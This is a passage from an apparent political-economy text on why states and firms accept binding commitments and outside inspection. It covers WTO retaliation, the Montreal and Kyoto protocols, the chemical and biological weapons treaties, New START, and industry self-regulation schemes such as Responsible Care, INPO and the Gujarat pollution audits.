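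Rosendorff and Milner think democracies may need escape clauses most, because voters and organised groups can punish their leaders for a sudden shock. The main users of these clauses were the United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia. This is consistent with the argument, but all four are also large trading economies with many trade lawyers, which could also explain the pattern. Rosendorff and Milner leave a proper test to others.

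Governments may exaggerate their troubles. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study agreements in which only the government itself knows how much pressure it is under. A price is useful here because other countries only have to check that the government has paid, not whether the emergency is real.

### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

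The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT rules in 1995, has tried to make retaliation both more credible and more limited. Under GATT, the losing country could veto a ruling against itself, and Downs and colleagues report that members used sanctions only once in its history. In the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask permission to raise its own tariffs by an amount equivalent to the harm.

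The threat of retaliation has worked fairly well between large economies. In March 2002, George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel and defended them under the escape clause. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its dispute panels, ruled in November 2003 that the tariffs broke the rules. The European Union had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month of the ruling.

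In December 2015 Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate for about $1 billion a year over American meat-labelling rules, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States instead paid Brazilian cotton growers about $147 million a year from 2010 so that it could keep its subsidies without Brazil retaliating.

Small countries have done much worse. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate for up to $21 million a year because the United States had shut out Antiguan online gambling companies. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, and few Americans would have noticed. Antigua was still asking for a settlement many years later.

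The system is also slow, and its penalties are not retroactive. Bush's steel tariffs lasted 21 months, and the United States faced no penalty for them. A penalty equal to the victim's loss is also not always large enough to deter a violation. Downs and colleagues argue that the penalty has to outweigh what the offender gains, and that fairness between the two is irrelevant.

### What happened after appeals stopped

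The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked appointments until only one member was left in December 2019, and that member's term ended in 2020. The United States was still blocking appointments in early 2026. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can now block it by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it the next month, after panels ruled against tariffs on steel and aluminium that Donald Trump had imposed in 2018. The winners in such cases cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

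American officials of both parties had complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted. One of their main complaints was that it had ruled against almost every use of the escape clause it reviewed, and repeatedly against the way the United States calculated anti-dumping duties. Rosendorff and Milner's argument implies that a government under pressure at home has more reason to abandon the system if judges make the legal exits too hard to use. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Trump's later tariffs went far beyond what any ordinary escape clause would have allowed.

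Other members have kept some of the old system going. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a temporary arrangement for arbitrators to hear appeals between them, and Japan and Britain joined later. Most trade between countries other than the United States has continued under WTO rules. This gives some support to the Chayeses, since these countries have not rushed to break the rules even though a losing country can now block a ruling. But they can still retaliate without permission, and a few years may be too short to tell.

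The largest test came in April 2025, when Trump announced new tariffs on almost every country. He called them "reciprocal", but his administration calculated the higher rates from each country's trade surplus with the United States, not from its tariffs on American goods. China retaliated, and by mid-April the United States was charging at least 145% on most Chinese goods and China 125% on American ones. In May they agreed to remove most of these increases temporarily. The European Union drew up a long list of American products to tax but never used it. In July it accepted a tariff of 15% on most of its exports and promised to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

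In terms of the inequality, r was close to zero for the United States in its dealings with Europe. The United States broke its commitments, yet the Europeans kept theirs and offered more. They could have retaliated, but the consequences would have been hard to bear because they depended on the American market and American military protection. A powerful country may therefore have less reason than others to accept a binding constraint, even if it gains just as much from other countries' compliance.

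In February 2026 the United States Supreme Court struck down the broadest of these tariffs in a case brought by importers and several American states. The Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not authorise them. Because this was a question of domestic law, the challengers did not need to show that the tariffs broke any promise to other countries. Within days, Trump introduced a new general tariff under a different law.

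## Four treaties the United States accepted or refused

The United States has joined some binding treaties and stayed out of others that look similar. In 1988 it ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 1997 it agreed to let international inspectors into private chemical plants, but in 2001 it refused a similar arrangement for biological facilities. Its democracy was about equally secure throughout, so a desire to lock in democracy cannot explain the difference. The reason must be the treaties' terms, who gained and lost from them at home, or who held office.

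### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most of these sprays.

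Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported one treaty and rejected the other mainly because of what each would do for Americans. His figures for Montreal come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and those for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

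| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties complying | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, with the United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with all parties complying | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, with the United States acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it. Sunstein cites projections that the ozone layer would shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the treaty. Under Kyoto, the benefit would not have covered the cost even if every party had kept its promises.

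The contrast is probably less sharp than it appears in the table. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the Senate had made its opposition clear, and Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the balance. The EPA also counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave the distant future a lot of weight. Climate studies that do the same find much larger benefits from cutting emissions. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change and how much deeper the remedies have to go.

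The affected companies also took different sides. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first dismissed the ozone theory as speculative, but in 1986 it backed an international limit. Sunstein thinks it was probably protecting its public image and saw a chance to sell substitutes, in which American firms had an advantage. Substitutes would sell badly if foreign rivals could keep making CFCs, so DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, a large exporter of CFCs, opposed strict limits until it too saw a market for substitutes. American companies mostly opposed Kyoto because nobody had a cheap replacement for coal and oil.

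The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. Richer members promised to halve their use by 1998, while developing countries could increase theirs for ten years before making cuts. China and India joined only after the richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs.

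Kyoto set limits only for industrialised countries and imposed no trade penalties on outsiders. The United States was to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level, although its emissions had already fallen 30% below that when its economy collapsed. In 2007 Sunstein expected most members of the European Union to miss their targets, but the fifteen older members met their joint target, helped somewhat by the financial crisis. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011 without penalty.

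### What the Senate asked for

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 for the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its main sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican. It advised the government not to sign a climate agreement that would do either of the following:

- set new limits for industrialised countries, unless developing countries also accepted specific new limits "within the same compliance period"
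- seriously harm the American economy

The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that Kyoto had no chance of ratification. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate.

The first condition required specific reciprocity. Developing countries had to commit themselves at the same time, though not to equal cuts, and could have agreed merely to slow the growth of their emissions. Senators had a practical reason to want this. The resolution notes that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the rich countries as early as 2015, in which case American cuts alone would achieve little.

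The Senate had not always insisted on equal timing. It unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Governments had already ruled out what the Senate was now asking for when they agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the new treaty would put no new limits on developing countries. Under the second condition, the Senate could have rejected a treaty even if China had matched every American cut.

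Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the American cost would have fallen from $325 billion to $91 billion if companies could have bought emission permits anywhere in the world, including in developing countries. Even $91 billion is more than seven times the $12 billion benefit, so the United States would have needed much larger emission cuts from other countries for its benefit to exceed its cost.

A later treaty helps separate the Senate's two conditions. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. China and other developing countries again got later deadlines. This time American manufacturers had substitutes to sell and supported the amendment, and Congress had ordered a similar reduction at home in 2020. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Senators also voted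 96 to 0 that the United States should try to end China's status as a developing country under the treaty. They disliked the unequal terms but accepted them when the treaty cost little and American companies stood to gain.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It has to cover private industry because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink.

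In a routine inspection, officials from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a plant that a government has declared and check that the declaration is accurate. Any member can also accuse another of a violation and demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The accused government may not refuse, but three quarters of the organisation's executive council can block a frivolous request.

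Managed access is the set of rules that protects secrets during a visit. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it keeps something from them, it must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it is obeying the treaty.

The American chemical industry's main association supported ratification. Its members had helped to design the inspection rules and had hosted trial visits, and they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because countries in the treaty must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

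The government was giving up very little militarily. Congress had already ordered it to destroy its chemical weapons by the end of 2004, so the treaty would mainly affect other countries. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997).

Approval came with 28 conditions. Several of those set by the U.S. Senate (1997) made inspections less intrusive or threatened a response if others misbehaved:

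- If a plant's owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an inspector leaks an American company's trade secrets and keeps his legal immunity, the United States withholds half of its yearly contribution.
- If another member's violation threatens American security, the President must seek a challenge inspection. If the violation continues for more than a year, he must ask the Senate whether it still supports membership.

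Congress went further the following year. Under the U.S. Code, the President may refuse any inspection he thinks could threaten national security, although the treaty gives governments no such right.

These conditions limited how much sovereignty the United States gave up, but it would also benefit less from the treaty if every country adopted them. A government hiding nerve gas would want to keep all samples in its own laboratories. In effect, Congress claimed exemptions that it would not have wanted Russia or Iran to have.

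The Senate also declared that the treaty served American interests only if every member strictly complied. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent in 2018. The United States imposed sanctions but stayed in the treaty, and in 2023 it finished destroying its own stockpile, more than a decade late. Leaving would not have punished anyone, because the United States did not want to make chemical weapons again. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

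### Why biology was different

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to help verify the ban. By 2001 they had a draft under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, let inspectors visit some of them, and accept an investigation if another member suspected a violation.

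On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol on biological weapons, even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that the United States also refused to support further efforts to negotiate such an agreement. The talks collapsed the following month.

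Mahley argued that inspections suited chemical weapons much better than biological ones. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and can be made economically only in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. A government's failure to declare one of these plants would itself look suspicious. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could make biological weapons, and the United States had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have covered only some of them, and inspectors would have visited only some of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.

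Suppose countries declared one relevant site in ten, and inspectors visited a tenth of the declared sites each year. The chance that they would visit any particular relevant site in a given year would be 1%, and they might still fail to recognise what they saw. In the earlier example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even patient governments would cheat unless the chance of detection in each round was at least 11%.

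The draft's supporters replied that inspectors did not have to catch every violation, because a government that had to submit declarations and might face a sudden investigation could never be sure of keeping a weapons programme secret. James Leonard, who had negotiated the original treaty for the United States, said that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer. He was speaking at the hearing where Mahley presented his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

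American drug companies did not want routine visits but were more willing to accept an investigation that followed a specific accusation. Their fear of losing trade secrets was reasonable. An inspector who took a sample of a valuable microbe could grow more of it, and Mahley warned that even the layout of a production line could reveal a company's methods. But drug factories already admitted government safety inspectors, and the draft had safeguards for confidential information. The governments of Britain, Germany and Switzerland supported the protocol even though their countries also had large drug companies.

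The American government also had secrets to protect. Mahley told the delegations that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts and copied a Soviet biological bomb. Officials said this work was defensive, but it would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

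A ban on biological weapons was probably harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, and inspections probably faced stronger opposition. Because verification was difficult, the United States could expect little from inspections abroad. That difficulty alone does not explain why the United States refused while its allies were ready to accept, since a useless inspection does little harm if it places little burden on those inspected. Drug companies, unlike chemical companies, had no exports at stake to make up for the risk of inspections, and the military and intelligence agencies preferred to keep inspectors out. Some delegations also wanted Western countries to abolish their export controls on biological materials, which gave the United States another reason to refuse.

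### Comparing the four cases

| Treaty | Domestic gain | Reciprocity | Verification | Sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ratified) | Very large, even without other countries | Developing countries had to act later, and outsiders lost trade | Governments reported production and trade, and few firms made CFCs | Low, since the United States had already begun to act |
| Kyoto Protocol (signed, never ratified) | Small compared with the cost | Developing countries had no limits, and outsiders lost no trade | Governments reported emissions, and experts reviewed the reports | High, because it affected energy use throughout the economy |
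| Chemical Weapons Convention (ratified) | Protected chemical exports | All members had the same duties, and outsiders lost some trade | Routine and challenge inspections | Moderate, and lower after the Senate's conditions |
| Biological weapons protocol (rejected) | No clear gain for industry | Same rules for all, but the United States had the most to reveal | Visits to a small share of relevant sites | High for biodefence, moderate for companies |

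Realists can explain why nobody made the United States accept a treaty it disliked, but not why it liked some treaties more than others, since it was powerful in all four cases. Ideational theorists can point to the American public's sincere alarm about skin cancer. They would have more trouble explaining why Ronald Reagan's administration, which was unenthusiastic about environmental rules, argued for stricter limits on CFCs than most of Europe wanted.

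Republican liberalism explains these decisions better through its broader claim that governments represent some groups more than others than through lock-in. DuPont and the chemical manufacturers wanted the two treaties the United States ratified. Energy companies opposed Kyoto, while drug companies and defence agencies had reason to oppose the biological protocol. Reciprocity explains the same pattern almost as well, because the United States could expect a large change in other countries' behaviour from each treaty it ratified and little from each one it refused.

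With only four cases, it is hard to tell which mattered more. The Kigali amendment suggests that domestic support can make up for unequal terms. The United States had also already decided to do much of what it promised in both ratified treaties. Downs and his colleagues would call these shallow commitments for the United States, even though they required a lot from others.

Party control does not explain the four decisions. One Republican president ratified the Montreal Protocol and another signed the chemical weapons treaty, which a Democratic president then persuaded a Republican Senate to approve. No Democratic senator voted against the Byrd-Hagel resolution. George W. Bush's administration rejected the biological weapons protocol, but American doubts predated it. In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley*, Mahley (1994) had said on behalf of the Clinton administration that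 governments must tailor verification to each type of weapon. The Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol talks in 2009.

The two-thirds rule for Senate approval of treaties did not decide any of these cases either. A treaty opposed 95–0 would fail under almost any rule, and the biological protocol never reached the Senate. The rule probably did affect the terms of the chemical weapons treaty. Clinton had the votes of all 45 Democrats and needed 22 Republicans to reach two thirds, but would have needed only six for a simple majority. That made it easier for Republicans to demand conditions.

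Domestic institutions may matter more in comparisons between countries. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* examines two countries that had not ratified Kyoto (the United States and Australia) and four parties that had (Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union). It considers elections, leaders' values and political institutions as well as the cost of compliance. Canada is an awkward case for Sunstein because it ratified in 2002, although its target was about as demanding as the American one and its emissions were rising faster. A Canadian prime minister with a parliamentary majority did not need the opposition's support. Australia refused to ratify until voters elected a new government in 2007, even though its target allowed an 8% increase in emissions.

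### The end of New START

Governments can also change their minds about treaties they have accepted. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). The treaty permitted only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021.

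Reciprocity appears to have weakened here without failing completely. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data in 2023, and that Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". But both countries said they were still observing its limits. According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States never accused Russia of exceeding them. The United States could also check much of Russia's compliance with its own intelligence.

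In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never officially replied. American officials mostly complained that the treaty left out China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". If Russia's conduct had been the main problem, the United States could have asked for inspections to resume in return for extending the limits.

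As in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the United States objected to limits that did not apply to a fast-growing rival. China may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. As China builds more, the same limit puts the United States at a greater disadvantage, even if Russia complies fully. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller, and Russia wants any broader treaty to include Britain and France.

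Despite such a change, the United States may want the same security from arms control as before and think that the old limits no longer provide it. But the choice of president also mattered. Trump's officials were already pressing for China's inclusion in 2020, whereas Joe Biden extended the treaty without China in 2021. The United States could also have kept the limits for one more year while seeking a broader deal.

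The two governments may have kept some restraint informally. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that nearly eight months after the treaty expired, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday".

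### Leaving international bodies

Changed preferences explain more of the other American exits. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol.

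The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026. Control of the White House changed before each reversal, while other members' conduct changed little. Paris also partly met the Senate's old demand, because China and India set targets too, although no country's target is legally binding.

The complaint about the World Health Organization sounded more like a demand for reciprocity. In his order, Trump said that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States despite having a much larger population. However, much of the gap came from voluntary donations, which the United States could have reduced without leaving.

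Party control therefore explains the recent exits much better than the four earlier decisions, partly because leaving a treaty takes far fewer people than joining one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, although some lawyers dispute their right to. Trump ordered the country out of the climate convention without a Senate vote, though the Senate had approved joining it in 1992. A president cannot repeal an ordinary law this way, so in the United States a treaty may bind a future government less firmly than a statute does.

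Trump did not include the Montreal Protocol or the Chemical Weapons Convention in the withdrawals he ordered in January 2026. American manufacturers stand to lose export markets if the United States leaves either treaty.

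## Why firms accept outside inspection

American chemical companies accepted treaty inspectors partly to protect their exports. Companies also let in outside inspectors when no treaty or law requires it, and sometimes pay for the inspection themselves. They give up some control over their plants and secrets, much as a state gives up some sovereignty, and several of their reasons are similar to those of states.

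A manager may accept outside inspection to get help resisting commercial pressure, much as a democratic government may accept binding constraints to limit what its successors can do. An idle reactor costs its owner a lot of money every day, so an engineer who wants to shut it down for repairs can easily lose the argument. A critical report from outside inspectors makes the engineer harder to ignore. It may also stop the next chief executive from cutting the safety budget, but only if the company cannot turn the inspectors away.

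Most other gains come from people outside the company. Customers who can't judge a product's safety themselves may pay more if an independent inspector has checked it. Insurers may charge less, and investors may worry less about an expensive accident.

A company may also accept a mild inspector to avoid a strict one. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks volunteer for its supervision. The banks had good reason to volunteer, because European regulators might otherwise have supervised them. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which examined how several industries police themselves, the programme left the banks to assess their own risks. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, the regulator's chairman ended the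 programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Reciprocity matters too. A company that spends money on safety when its rivals don't will have higher costs than they do. If they all have to spend it, they can pass much of the cost on to their customers.

### Where companies differ from states

Company managers answer mainly to shareholders, directors and lenders rather than to voters. People who live next to a chemical plant, for example, usually have no say in who runs it. Under a trade agreement, foreign complaints can alert voters to a breach, and those voters can remove the leader. A bad inspection report puts similar pressure on a company only if it reaches someone who can hurt the company, such as a large customer, an insurer or a regulator.

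Governments can also compel companies to accept inspection. France can order a French refinery to admit inspectors and close it if it refuses, but no world government can order France to admit them. A company that volunteers may therefore only be accepting inspection before it is forced to. Governments still have some reason to prefer volunteers, because they often cannot match industry salaries and so lack staff who understand the technology as well as the companies do.

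Two governments may promise each other restraint and punish cheating, but rival companies that do the same may be violating competition law. Regulators have reason to distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Even companies with better intentions may need a government's assurance before they can enforce a safety agreement among themselves.

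### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

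In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its members, who produced most of the country's chemicals. It had another reason to act, because Congress was considering changes to the Clean Air Act at about the same time (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). Jennifer Nash also observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust.

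The programme had six codes with more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

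King and Lenox tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used a government register of toxic emissions that covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of companies in the programme rose from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. Because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of methanol, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year:

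relative emissions = weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and type

A company improved if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next.

The companies that joined were mostly those with a reputation to protect. They were larger, depended more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised. The companies that joined also polluted more than others in the same lines of business, so they had more to learn from the programme and more reason to use it as cover.

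Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which could have skewed the comparison. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

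The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Members may have got what they wanted anyway. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after the industry's crisis, and less once the programme existed. A trade association can protect its members' reputation whether or not their plants get any cleaner.

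The record on accidents is better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that participation reduced accidents. Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. They therefore used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which should affect a company's decision to join but not its accidents. If they are right, companies may have taken the codes more seriously for accidents than for emissions because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither.

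### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can check companies and penalise them. In 2002 the association announced a rule that seemed to provide the checks but not the penalties. Every member would have to hire an accredited auditing firm to examine its headquarters and some of its plants every three years. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

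The association had a commercial reason for the change. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that American law covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002. Membership therefore did little to distinguish a company.

To measure what certification achieved, they compared how emissions changed at two groups of plants:

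effect = change at members' plants − change at other chemical plants

This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. Their published article of the same name (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used the same method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Accidents are rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, but the two studies give little reason to think the auditors changed much.

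The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, which told them little about how much pollution came out of its chimneys. Audits of management systems can still be useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, another international standard for management systems, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

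### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months after the commission's report, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Nuclear power companies accepted outside inspection because they believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this danger. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," an executive says in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Chemical companies had a similar worry, but there were far more of them, and they competed for customers. Most electricity companies at the time had a local monopoly, so they lost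 little by showing one another how they worked.

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. Roughly a third are its own permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one visit. In 2011 the oil spill commission reported that INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.

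Each site then receives a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president meets privately with the companies' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. About 40% of sites were getting a 1, and most of the rest got a 2. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it to the others at that meeting. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

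Companies also pay less for insurance when their sites get good grades. The industry's jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants and some of the income lost when they stop running. It expects its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no company had ever left. This nearly locks companies in, because a new chief executive who dislikes the inspectors cannot dismiss them without putting the company's insurance at risk.

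INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them, even after more visits and letters. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's nuclear safety agency, ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel set up by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

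INPO had been applying pressure for over two years before the NRC closed the plant. INPO has no legal power over its members, but it reports serious problems to the NRC. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and think this helps explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

Very few outsiders see INPO's inspection reports. INPO defended this secrecy in GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. It argued that if the public could read the inspection reports, employees would be less open with inspectors, and companies would try to avoid criticism instead of aiming for excellence. The NRC's inspectors had to read the reports at the plant but could not take copies. The insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive them.

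Even with a strong regulator, secrecy sometimes left the public less informed. The NRC issued about 90 public safety notices a year, but on about 12 occasions over two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the companies privately. GAO recommended that the NRC always publish. In 1982 the NRC had also cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar. GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

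American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by 2011 than in the 1980s. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its own rules and inspections over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and that its dependence on the industry's money is a conflict of interest. But the industry pays INPO collectively, so no single plant can choose or replace its inspectors.

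### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, persuaded the regulator to let them try something else. They took 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

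- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, a suspiciously large number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For dust and soot, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, pollution from those in the new system was lower by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varies between plants).

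The four changes took effect together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Random assignment alone might achieve little if auditors could still save money by inventing their readings.

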